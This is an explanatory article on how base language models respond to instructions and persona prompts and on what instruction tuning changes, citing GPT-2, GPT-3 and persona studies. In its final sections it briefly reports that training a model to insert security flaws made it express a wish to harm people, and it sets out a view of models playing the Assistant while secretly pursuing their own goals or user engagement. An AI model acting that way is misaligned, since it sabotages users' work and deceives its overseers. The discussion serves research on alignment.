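# How base language models respond to instructions and personas, and what instruction tuning changes

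## What is a base model, and what is instruction tuning?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, much of it web pages, with the sole goal of predicting the next piece. A model that has had only this training is a *base model*. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and first GPT-3 models (2020) are examples. *Instruction tuning* is further training on requests paired with good responses, and the assistants that most people know, such as ChatGPT, have all had it. Base models and instruction-tuned models react differently to a prompt that asks for a task. They also differ, less obviously, when a prompt describes a person or social group whose views the model should reproduce, which matters to anyone who wants to use language models in place of survey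 respondents.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was", to a base model and an instruction-tuned model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that same Llama model further, also names Bush, then gives the dates of his two terms and stops. A base model and a model made by training it further form a *matched pair*, and comparing them is the clearest way to see what the later training changed.

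*Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter in the web edition of Lambert's RLHF Book, uses the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. An instruction-tuned model answers "Paris".

### Tokens and the next-token loss

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2's tokens come from byte pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often appear side by side. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), who introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, stopped the method from merging letters with punctuation because it was using up vocabulary entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". The final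 vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

A text x is then a sequence of tokens s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, and its probability is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each token given all the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward, so developers take logarithms and flip the sign. The result is the *next-token loss*:

L = −[log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)]

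Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters (1.5 billion in the largest GPT-2) to make the loss L small over the whole training set. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to L, using natural logarithms. If it gives a probability of 0.01, the token adds 4.6. L counts every token in the same way, with no distinction between a request and the reply to it.

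What a base model learns therefore depends on its training text. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues collected the pages behind 45 million links posted on the forum site Reddit. They used only links that had earned at least three "karma", a rough sign that other people found them worth reading. After they cleaned the data and removed duplicates, about 8 million documents remained, or 40 gigabytes of text. They also removed Wikipedia pages because many test sets draw on them.

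### A prompt is the start of a text

To produce text, a program feeds the model some tokens and gets back a probability for each token in the vocabulary. It draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats until the model produces a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. This process is called *sampling*.

Users can change how a model samples tokens. A low "temperature" makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Top-k sampling, which OpenAI used for its published GPT-2 samples, keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen share of the total probability. OpenAI's developer reference explains that a top-p of 0.1 keeps only the tokens that make up the top 10% of the probability. These settings matter for any study that counts sampled answers, because the same model gives less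 varied answers when sampling favors the most likely tokens more strongly.

The *prompt* is the text the user supplies. A base model treats it as the opening of a document and outputs a guess at how the document continues. OpenAI (2020) described its first commercial interface to GPT-3 this way, writing that the system returns a completion, "attempting to match the pattern you gave it". *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019), which announced GPT-2, called the model "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the text before it.

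GPT-2's errors on the LAMBADA test, which asks for the last word of a passage, show how literally a base model just continues text. Radford and colleagues found that most of its wrong answers were good continuations of the sentence but could not have been its final word. The model had no signal that the sentence was about to end. When they filtered out candidate words that rarely end a sentence, accuracy rose from 52.66% to 63.24%, with no change to the model.

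*Conditioning* means changing the probabilities of what comes next by changing the text before it, while leaving the model's parameters the same. For example, a *few-shot prompt* includes some worked examples of a task, so that the most likely continuation is another correct example. The same method can produce a crude assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how researchers in 2021 put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's request and let a base model write the assistant's next reply.

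Base models also condition on the characters in a text. Marks and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the AI company Anthropic, the opening of a story in which Linda hopes that her former colleague David will recommend her for a job. The model's continuation ends with David, who wants the job himself, writing her a lukewarm reference. They argue that a model has to represent what each character believes and wants to predict such a text well, so pretraining produces a model that can simulate many different people. They call these simulated characters *personas*.

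Researchers can also read a model's next-token probabilities directly, without sampling. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and recorded the probability of each answer letter as the next token. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1, leaving out the option to refuse. For example, if a model gives A 0.30, B 0.12, C 0.06 and D 0.02, and the remaining 0.50 goes to tokens that are not answers, the rescaled probabilities are 60%, 24%, 12% and 4%. This is the model's *answer distribution*, which can be compared directly with the shares of real respondents who chose each option. The method produces an answer distribution even if, as in this example, the model would have written something other than an answer half the time. A base model that is bad at answering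 on request can still hold usable information about how a group answers.

### What post-training adds

Conditioning changes the text in front of the model, whereas training changes the model. *Post-training* is the name for all training after pretraining, and it usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce example responses to prompts. The loss is the same next-token loss as before, with one change. Developers leave the tokens of the prompt out of the sum, so the model learns to write responses and does not learn to write users' questions:

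L(SFT) = −[log p(r₁ | prompt) + log p(r₂ | prompt, r₁) + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of the example response. The updates are smaller than in pretraining. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. Behavior can still change quickly. In an exercise in the RLHF Book, a small OLMo 2 base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

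*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually comes after SFT. People rank several outputs for the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, on those rankings. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. According to Lambert, SFT adjusts the model token by token towards one given response, while RLHF works on whole responses and also shows the model which ones to avoid. OpenAI used both methods to make InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

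Post-training also teaches the model a fixed layout for conversations, called the *chat template*. Special tokens mark where each message starts and ends, and a label shows whether it comes from the user, the assistant or the system. The system message, or *system prompt*, comes first and gives standing instructions that the user normally does not see, such as to be a friendly chatbot who talks like a pirate. When the user asks a question, the software wraps it in these markers and adds the opening marker of an assistant message, and the model continues from there. An instruction-tuned model is therefore still continuing a text, but the text now ends at a marker that was followed by a response in all of its conversation training. A base model has no marker for a response, and its only special tokens mark the beginning and end of a text or serve as padding.

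### One persona, two kinds of prompt

Any prompt that says who is supposed to be speaking is a *persona prompt*. There are two quite different ways to write one. An *instruction prompt* tells the model what to do:

> Pretend you are a Democrat. How much do you worry about gun violence: a great deal, a fair amount, not too much, or not at all?

A *document-style prompt* gives the same information as part of a text for the model to continue:

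> Politically, I am a Democrat. A pollster once asked me how much I worry about gun violence: a great deal, a fair amount, not too much, or not at all. I told her that I worry

To a base model, these two prompts are the openings of different documents, even though they mean much the same thing to a person. The first could begin a classroom worksheet, which would naturally continue with more exercises, or a forum post that goes on to complain about the question. The second breaks off in the middle of a Democrat's sentence, so almost any sensible continuation gives a Democrat's answer.

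Santurkar and colleagues used three forms of persona prompt. PORTRAY instructs the model to pretend to be a member of a group. The other two are document-style. BIO gives a free-text answer to a biographical question, and QA shows a survey question, such as one about party affiliation, with the answer already chosen. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applies the same three forms to reward models. Such studies measure *steerability*, which is how closely a model's answers match a group's answers once the prompt names that group. A low score can have two causes. The model may lack a good picture of the group, or the prompt may use a form that this kind of model does not respond to. Testing only one form on a base model does not show which cause is responsible.

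### Which "GPT-3"?

Much of the early evidence on groups comes from OpenAI's models, whose names are easy to confuse. OpenAI sold GPT-3 as a set of "engines". The original engines, from smallest to largest, were ada, babbage, curie and davinci, which was the full model with 175 billion parameters. The tuned engines came later and had very similar names. The following sorting is based on OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, and its 2023 announcement *GPT-4 API general availability*.

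| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (four sizes, 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters) | Base model |
| ada, babbage, curie, davinci | Base models, the original GPT-3 |
| code-davinci-002 | On OpenAI's list of base models |
| curie-instruct-beta, davinci-instruct-beta | Early instruction-tuned models |
| text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001, text-davinci-001, -002 and -003 | Instruction-tuned models |
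| babbage-002, davinci-002 | Base models, the 2023 replacements for the original four |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Instruction-tuned, the replacement for the "text-" engines |

The prefix "text-" is a good clue that an engine was tuned, but not proof. Engines whose names begin with "text-search" or "text-similarity" turn text into lists of numbers for comparison and don't generate text. The suffix "002" is less reliable, because it appears on both tuned and base models. Text-davinci-002 is tuned, while code-davinci-002 is on the base list. Davinci-002 is a different base model, and OpenAI's *davinci-002* page states that such models "are not trained with instruction following". Training also varied among the tuned engines. OpenAI used only supervised fine-tuning for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, but used reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003.

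Many papers also write "GPT-3" for any of these. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked models to rate texts as a person of a given gender, race, age, education and political affiliation would. Their list of models includes GPT-3, citing the original 2020 paper, but the entry begins "We use InstructGPT", and they state that they chose only instruction-tuned models. Someone who reads about the result second-hand, as a finding about "GPT-3", could easily take it for evidence about a base model. The loose usage is understandable, since InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3 and started from its parameters, but it hides whether the model was instruction-tuned, which readers need to know when studying what instruction tuning changes.

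Before counting a "GPT-3" result as evidence about base models, a reader has to find the engine name, which is often in the methods section or an appendix. For other companies' models, even the name may not show whether the model is a base model. Santurkar and colleagues grouped AI21 Labs' j1-grande with the base models, but warned in a footnote that it might have been tuned, because the company had not said enough about its training. Researchers can no longer rerun the old experiments. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 engines in January 2024, set September 28, 2026 as the end date for babbage-002 and davinci-002, and now marks both as shut down in its *All models* list.

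## What do GPT-2 and GPT-3 do with a bare instruction?

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, shows how GPT-3 responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 wrote four more requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution for a six-year-old. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth.

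Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports nearly the same example from an interview with Jan Leike, a researcher at OpenAI. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* slightly misdescribes it, writing that GPT-3 "might explain the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang". This implies that GPT-3 answered the wrong question, when its output didn't explain anything.

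The tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3 described here date from 2019 to 2022, and the results may not hold for newer base models.

### What GPT-3 wrote instead of an answer

Ouyang and colleagues printed about a dozen more GPT-3 outputs, with no text added before the prompt to guide the model. In several, as in the moon-landing example, GPT-3 wrote more prompts like the one it was given. A request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece produced three more story assignments in French. Another prompt defined "serendipity" and ended with "Use the word in a sentence." GPT-3 wrote three new definitions of serendipity, each followed by the same request. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 listed other questions, including how to get away with murder.

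When a prompt included a longer text, GPT-3 sometimes continued that text instead of following the instruction. One prompt contained a request for a shopping list, followed by a stuffed zucchini recipe that broke off before the baking step. GPT-3 wrote that step, which was to bake uncovered at 350° for 20 to 25 minutes. Another prompt contained a news story on unemployment claims and a request for two bullet points about the job market, one positive and one negative. GPT-3 wrote three more paragraphs of news, ending with a quotation from an economist.

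GPT-3 did answer some prompts. Given an obituary of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three numbered questions, it gave three numbered answers, though the first was wrong. It also answered a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, saying that the ball would bounce off because pumpkins are strong magnets. Another prompt showed code that finds prime numbers and ended with the word "Description:". GPT-3 described the code correctly, then added a section called "Solution:" that explained it again line by line. When asked about the purpose of a list in another piece of code, GPT-3 gave four multiple-choice options with no answer marked in the output that Ouyang and colleagues published, but they noted that it answers this question about half the time.

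They chose many of these prompts to illustrate particular behaviors, and picked five others from a set of fifteen to show a range of tasks. They did not select among the outputs. The samples are therefore good evidence of the kinds of text GPT-3 wrote, but not of how often it wrote each kind.

### The Turking Test

In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) counted how often GPT-2 failed to follow instructions. They had applied for access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and were still waiting, so they used the largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters). The test is named after Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers have used such workers to write many of the datasets that train and test language models, and the instructions the workers received still exist. Efrat and Levy gave GPT-2 versions of those instructions for three datasets, then tested it on four much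 simpler tasks.

| Task | What GPT-2 had to write | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Three new captions for a photo, given one caption: one true, one possibly true, one false | 0.4% |
| SQuAD | Questions that a passage in a given Wikipedia paragraph answers | 0.2% |
| NewsQA | Short-answer questions about a news story, given its highlights | 4.2% |
| Listing nouns | All the nouns in a sentence | 9.0% |
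| Listing nouns with a condition | For example, only the plural nouns that start with a vowel | 3.5% |
| nth word | For example, the fourth word of a sentence | 2.0% |
| nth letter | For example, the fourth letter of a sentence | 1.3% |

GPT-2 produced 500 outputs for each of the three dataset tasks, five for each of 100 source texts. Two of the outputs were correct for SNLI, one for SQuAD and 21 for NewsQA.

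Efrat and Levy made the test about as easy as they could. They tried several wordings of each instruction and kept the one that worked best. They replaced visual cues on the original web forms, such as text boxes, with lines like "Write questions about them:", because without such lines GPT-2 got nothing right on any of the three dataset tasks. They picked source texts that human workers had found easy. For SQuAD, they required three questions instead of five and didn't require answers. For SNLI, they accepted the three captions in any order and without labels.

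The scoring was lenient too. Ten college graduates judged the dataset and noun-listing outputs. They counted an output as correct if it started with a correct answer and then ran on into irrelevant text, since GPT-2 rarely produced the token that ends a text. They also didn't penalize an introductory line such as "Here are the nouns of the sentence:". For each task, Efrat and Levy tried both top-p sampling at 0.9 and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and reported whichever scored higher. On the dataset tasks, greedy decoding scored 0% in early trials.

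They then applied a looser check, which was whether an output would have been correct for some other source text. Suppose the caption is about five children playing a video game, and GPT-2 writes that a man is walking, that a man in a blue hat is walking, and that a man is sitting on a bench. Those three captions are wrong for the photo of the children but would be fine for a photo of a man in a hat walking. In a sample of 50 outputs per task, 12% passed for SNLI, 6% for SQuAD and 22% for NewsQA, so most outputs did not even have the right form.

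#### What the wrong outputs looked like

Efrat and Levy sorted the mistakes in 150 outputs from each of the dataset tasks. GPT-2 continued the source text in 24% of the NewsQA outputs and 17% of the SNLI outputs, but only 3% of the SQuAD outputs, where the source texts are longer. In one NewsQA example, the highlights described an app for dissecting a virtual cadaver. Under the heading for questions, GPT-2 wrote another highlight, saying that scientists say the new apps offer a new way of studying anatomy.

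GPT-2 continued the instructions in 19% of SNLI outputs. After a caption about a young man playing a racing game, it wrote "See if your caption reveals what the dog is doing" and started a new example. This most closely resembles the moon-landing output, where GPT-3 also wrote more instructions.

The dog came from the instructions, which used a photo of two dogs as a worked example. GPT-2 treated such examples as part of the task in 11% of SNLI outputs and 6% of NewsQA outputs, and those outputs were wrong every time. For a photo of a woman in sunglasses on the phone, two of GPT-2's three captions were about puppies chasing a stick and animals outdoors, both copied from the example. The NewsQA instructions had an example about the politician Sarah Palin. When the highlights were about the auction of a rhinestone-studded glove, GPT-2 produced a question about whether the item fits Palin's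 personality.

SQuAD's instructions contained no example to copy. In 38% of the outputs for SQuAD, every question was either unrelated to the paragraph or general enough to fit any paragraph, such as "Was the passage organized or extensive?"

Explicit prohibitions had little visible effect. The NewsQA instructions ruled out "why" questions and most "how" questions because their answers are not short, but 49% of outputs contained at least one prohibited question. In one case, highlights about an Italian football match led to three questions that all began with "Why". Efrat and Levy did not test the same instructions without the prohibition, so it is unclear whether it reduced the number of such questions.

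#### The simple tasks

GPT-2 did badly even on one-sentence instructions, so length alone may not explain its difficulty with the long instructions written for paid workers. When prompted in a single sentence to list nouns, it got 9 of 100 right, mostly for short sentences. Adding a condition cut accuracy to 3.5% over 689 prompts. On the nth-word task, GPT-2 scored below the 6.4% that a program would get by always answering "the". On the nth-letter task, it scored 1.3%, while always answering "e" would score 13.8%.

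GPT-2 probably failed partly because it couldn't do the tasks, rather than because it didn't respond to the instruction. It processes text as tokens, so it doesn't receive the letters of a common word separately, and it may have been unable to count to the seventeenth word in any format. But in 46% of nth-word outputs and 59% of nth-letter outputs, GPT-2 repeated the sentence or the whole prompt instead of giving a wrong count. Of the repetitive outputs that Efrat and Levy sampled, 96% of those for the nth-letter task began with the sentence from the prompt, but none of those for the nth-word task did, although the two prompts were almost identical.

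### Cues and examples that worked

GPT-2 could perform tasks if the prompt had a different form. Radford and colleagues had shown this a year earlier by adding "TL;DR:" after news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. It is short for "too long; didn't read", and people on web forums write it before a summary. GPT-2 then generated 100 tokens, and they kept the first three sentences as the summary.

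They scored the results with ROUGE, a family of measures that count how many words or word sequences an output shares with a human-written reference text. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 out of 100 with the cue and 15.0 without it, so six characters of text were enough to change what the model did with an article. The summaries were weak, though. Three random sentences from the article scored 21.0, and GPT-2 often got details wrong, such as the number of cars in a crash.

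*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, mainly used few-shot prompts, which contain many worked examples, but also tested prompts with one example or none. In one test, GPT-3 had to recover a word that had random punctuation marks or spaces between its letters. It got 8.3% right with only a written instruction to unscramble the letters, 45.4% with one worked example, and 67.2% with up to 100 examples.

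Examples mattered much less when the prompt's layout already showed where the answer should go. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% when given only a question after "Q:" followed by "A:", and 71.2% when also given examples. GPT-3 failed at some tasks even with many examples. It correctly reversed the letters of a word less than 1% of the time.

OpenAI's own description in 2022 was that users could coax GPT-3 into performing tasks with "carefully engineered text prompts".

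### Written instructions for GPT-3

With GPT-3, researchers could repeat the Turking Test's question on a model about a hundred times larger. In *NATURAL-INSTRUCTIONS*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) also started from instructions for paid workers, but split them into 61 small tasks. They rewrote each task in a standard format with a one-line prompt, a longer definition, a list of things to avoid, and examples of good and bad outputs. They tested the base engine davinci on 35 of the tasks, with 50 inputs each.

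The main measure was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the output and the reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding a written definition to the one-line prompt raised davinci's score only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.16. With good examples and no description of the task, it scored 0.24, the same as with the full instructions, which included examples.

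Mishra and colleagues also trained BART, a 140-million-parameter model, on the other 26 tasks and their instructions. With full instructions, it scored 0.28 on the 35 test tasks, slightly better than GPT-3, which is 1,200 times its size but had no such training.

On three tasks that Mishra and colleagues studied more closely, davinci's score rose from 0.18 with the full instructions to 0.23 when they removed the examples of what not to write. In a separate check, they looked through outputs by hand for errors. One task in this check was to write a wrong answer to a question, as for a multiple-choice test. Of 30 outputs for that task, 23% gave the right answer instead, and 20% copied an answer from the examples in the instructions, much as GPT-2 had copied the puppies. All 30 contained superfluous text, even though the software cut every output off after 16 tokens.

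Superfluous text makes scores like these hard to interpret. ROUGE-L usually combines two fractions, where m is the length of the longest shared sequence:

P = m / (words in the output)

R = m / (words in the reference)

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is the single word "Yes". A model that writes "Yes" and stops scores 1. A model that writes "Yes" and then 49 other words has P = 0.02 and R = 1, so it scores 0.04. Both outputs would have been correct under the rules of the Turking Test.

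The lowest published score comes from *Self-Instruct* (2022), which gave davinci the definitions of 119 language tasks, without examples, and reported a ROUGE-L of 6.8 out of 100. An early InstructGPT engine, text-davinci-001, scored 40.8. *Self-Instruct* concluded that the original GPT-3 "basically cannot follow human instructions at all", since its outputs were mostly irrelevant and repetitive and failed to stop at the right point. But the test used no stop sequences, which are strings that tell the software to end the output, so a correct answer followed by a long stretch of extra text would have scored close to zero. T5-LM, an 11-billion-parameter Google model that also had no instruction tuning, scored 25.7 on the same tasks. The 6.8 therefore reflects GPT-3 in that particular setup and is not a typical score for a base model. People who graded outputs for another 252 everyday instructions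 also found GPT-3 largely unable to respond, though they too marked down valid answers that ran on into irrelevant text.

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested davinci on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" does not follow from a sentence that says none have turned up yet. They avoided the problem of length by comparing the probabilities davinci gave to "yes" and "no" as the next token and taking the more probable word as its answer, without having it write anything. Always answering "yes" would score 52.7%.

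With an instruction and no examples, davinci still did little better than chance. Webson and Pavlick could reproduce the better result that Brown and colleagues had reported on this dataset, but only with the exact prompt from the GPT-3 paper. Every other wording they tried, including clear ones, gave chance performance. Capitalization also affected the answers, and davinci often preferred "yes" to "no" but "No" to "Yes" for the same pair of sentences.

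They then put 16 worked examples before each question and varied the text around the sentences. Some prompts gave a proper instruction, such as "Are we justified in saying that" followed by the second sentence. Others gave an instruction for a different task, either a related one such as spotting paraphrases or an unrelated one such as spotting sports news. Some replaced the instruction with an irrelevant remark, for example about how long to boil bonito flakes for soup stock.

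| Text in the prompt, with 16 examples | Median accuracy of davinci |
|---|---|
| Proper instruction | 65% |
| Instruction for a related task | 65% |
| Instruction for an unrelated task | 62% |
| Irrelevant remark | 61% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Webson and Pavlick ran each GPT-3 prompt only once, because of the cost and OpenAI's monthly quota, so they could have missed a small benefit from proper instructions. Davinci scored below 50% when given the two sentences with no other text, so the words around them in the other prompts did affect its answers.

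Webson and Pavlick point out that a model may score near chance without examples either because it fails to use the instruction or because it can't do the task. The 16 examples help to separate these explanations. They raised davinci from near chance to about 65%, so it had some ability that the instruction alone had not brought out. With the examples, an irrelevant remark about soup stock worked almost as well as a correct description of the task.

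## Why does predicting text not amount to following instructions?

In a base model's training text, a request is sometimes followed by an answer, as on a help forum, and sometimes by another request, as on a worksheet. The next-token loss treats both cases alike, so the model learns how often each occurs and in what contexts. Its continuation of a user's request therefore depends on where similar sentences usually appear.

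### A request is evidence about the document

Documents come in types, such as news articles, worksheets and interviews, and each type continues in its own way. Pretraining text rarely carries a label for its type, so a model has to predict from the words so far, which usually fit several types at once. The best prediction weighs all of them. If d stands for a document type, then

p(next token | prompt) = Σ p(d | prompt) × p(next token | prompt, d)

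where the sum runs over every type. The factor p(d | prompt) is the probability that this prompt comes from a document of type d. The other factor is the probability of the token if it does.

This equation is a rule of probability, so it holds exactly for the training text. A base model's probabilities should come close to this sum because other probabilities would give a higher loss, but that is an empirical claim. A network could produce such probabilities without storing anything like a list of document types.

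Take the request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, which GPT-3 continued with more requests. All figures in this example are invented.

| Document type | Weight after the bare request | Chance that an answer comes next | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of exercises | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Article | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Question with an answer | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.190 |

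This model would answer 19% of the time, however much it had learned about the moon landing.

Now put "Q:" before the request and "A:" after it. Suppose that 45% of documents with a question and an answer use these labels, against 1% of lists of exercises and 0.6% of articles. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on new evidence, multiplies each old weight by the matching share:

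List of exercises: 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.0060

Article: 0.25 × 0.006 = 0.0015

Question with an answer: 0.15 × 0.45 = 0.0675

These add up to 0.075, and dividing each by that total gives new weights of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90. The chance of an answer is now

0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.816

or about 82%. The real effect would be larger, because "A:" also makes an answer more likely within a list or an article. The labels add no information about the moon and leave the model's parameters alone. They only make it much less likely that the text is a worksheet.

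A prohibition such as "do not write 'why' questions" helps a base model only if texts containing that sentence usually go on to obey it. Many such texts are guidelines that nobody carries out on the same page, which may be why GPT-2 broke this rule so often. This limits what Efrat and Levy describe as a clear advantage of instructions over examples, that they can state outright what not to do.

### The same sum for a persona

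Two prompts could ask a Democrat about gun violence. The instruction prompt is "You are a Democrat. How much do you worry about gun violence?" The document-style prompt is an interview in which the speaker has already said that she votes for the Democrats. The interviewer asks her the same question, and the text stops where her reply begins.

| Document type | Weight after the instruction | Weight after the interview | Chance that a Democrat's answer comes next |
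|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire or worksheet | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Online argument | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Interview with a Democrat | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The probability of a Democrat's answer is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.23 after the instruction and about 0.86 after the interview.

The gap looks much smaller when the answer distribution is rescaled to exclude every case in which no answer follows, as Santurkar and colleagues did. Suppose the model produces an answer, from a Democrat or anyone else, 33% of the time after the instruction and 88% of the time after the interview. Democrats then give about 70% of the answers after the instruction and 98% after the interview. If 80% of Democrats and 40% of other people worry "a great deal", the rescaled share for that option is 68% with the instruction and 79% with the interview. Rescaling would therefore make the instruction appear to work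 fairly well, even though the model would mostly ignore it when writing freely.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the sum over speakers instead of document types:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the conversation so far, and z is the state of a possible speaker, including emotions, beliefs and goals. The integral is the equivalent of the sum above for states that vary continuously. One can picture the model generating an utterance by sampling a speaker who fits the conversation and then sampling something that speaker would say.

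When researchers simulate a group such as Democrats, the label fits tens of millions of people, so two runs of the same prompt may produce people who contradict each other. Kang and colleagues don't count this as a model error, because each run has drawn a different person. Researchers who want a single consistent person have to add each new trait to the prompt before the next question, or start from a long life story that few people could have told.

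They argue that instruction tuning breaks this link between context and speaker. The tuned model's personality hardly depends on c any more, because developers want one consistent voice. To test this, they measured how predictable a model's own outputs and real people's next turns in a conversation were to each model in seven matched pairs of base and tuned models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters. The two were about equally predictable to base models. Tuned models could predict their own outputs very well, but human text much less well. This is good evidence that base models stay close to what people write, but it doesn't show that they do so by inferring a speaker.

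### From authors to personas

Better evidence on that point comes from *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), which describes an experiment where the hidden author of each text is known. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small language model on them.

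The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but many single articles don't. The model reproduced this pattern. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A simple classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the model from the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. So the model had inferred the author's type, stored it, and used it to choose what came next, although it was trained only to predict text.

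Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a language model on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One neuron tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. Its value predicted whether a film review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing it at a high or low value made the model generate positive or negative reviews.

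Andreas's third example concerns TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people on the internet usually get wrong. About 38% of model answers were true with a standard question-and-answer prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fewer than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The prompts contained no facts about the test questions, so they changed the kind of author the model imitated, not what it had learned. He also prints some sample outputs of his own, but they come from text-davinci-002, a tuned model, so they are weak evidence about base models.

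In the same year, janus, a pseudonymous online writer, described GPT models as simulators and the characters in their outputs as simulacra. On this view, a model is like the laws of physics, which apply equally to a person with goals and to a falling rock. The model can produce characters that have goals without having any itself.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, took up these terms and focused on base models. Their main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. This happens because the chatbot only gave answers consistent with its previous ones, each ruling out some objects, and never picked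 an object at the start. They argue that characters work the same way: a prompt leaves many of them possible, and every further line narrows the set. A one-line request narrows it very little, since its writer could be a curious child or a teacher about to write a second exercise.

Unlike Andreas, they take no position on whether the network represents these characters internally. They offer a way of describing behavior, which they illustrate with the twenty-questions game, but they report no counts from it.

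Marks and colleagues extended the idea to tuned models and credited these earlier writers. According to their *persona selection model*, post-training selects and refines one of the personas learned in pretraining, the Assistant, and each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Researchers have found that training a model to insert security flaws into code can also make it express a wish to harm people. Under the persona selection model, this happens because someone who sabotages code that another person asked for is probably malicious, so the examples suggest that the Assistant is too. The same training no longer has this broad effect if the user's message in each example explicitly requests flawed code, because providing it then suggests only that the Assistant is obedient.

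The theory therefore explains training in the same way that the document-type account explains prompts. It also predicts that a tuned model will behave like a base model when the text doesn't look like a conversation. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format. The model treated them as a string inside a Jupyter notebook, a file format that mixes code and text, and filled in the file's technical details. This can happen even with the chat format. When a user's whole message was "{prompt}", a placeholder used in programming, Claude Opus 4.5 continued it as a Python script.

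#### What the persona selection model may leave out

Marks and colleagues call it an open question how much of an assistant's behavior the persona explains, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the model is a neutral engine, like a computer's operating system, and all goals belong to the characters it runs. At the other end, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant while that is useful. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas to serve an aim none of them has, such as keeping users engaged.

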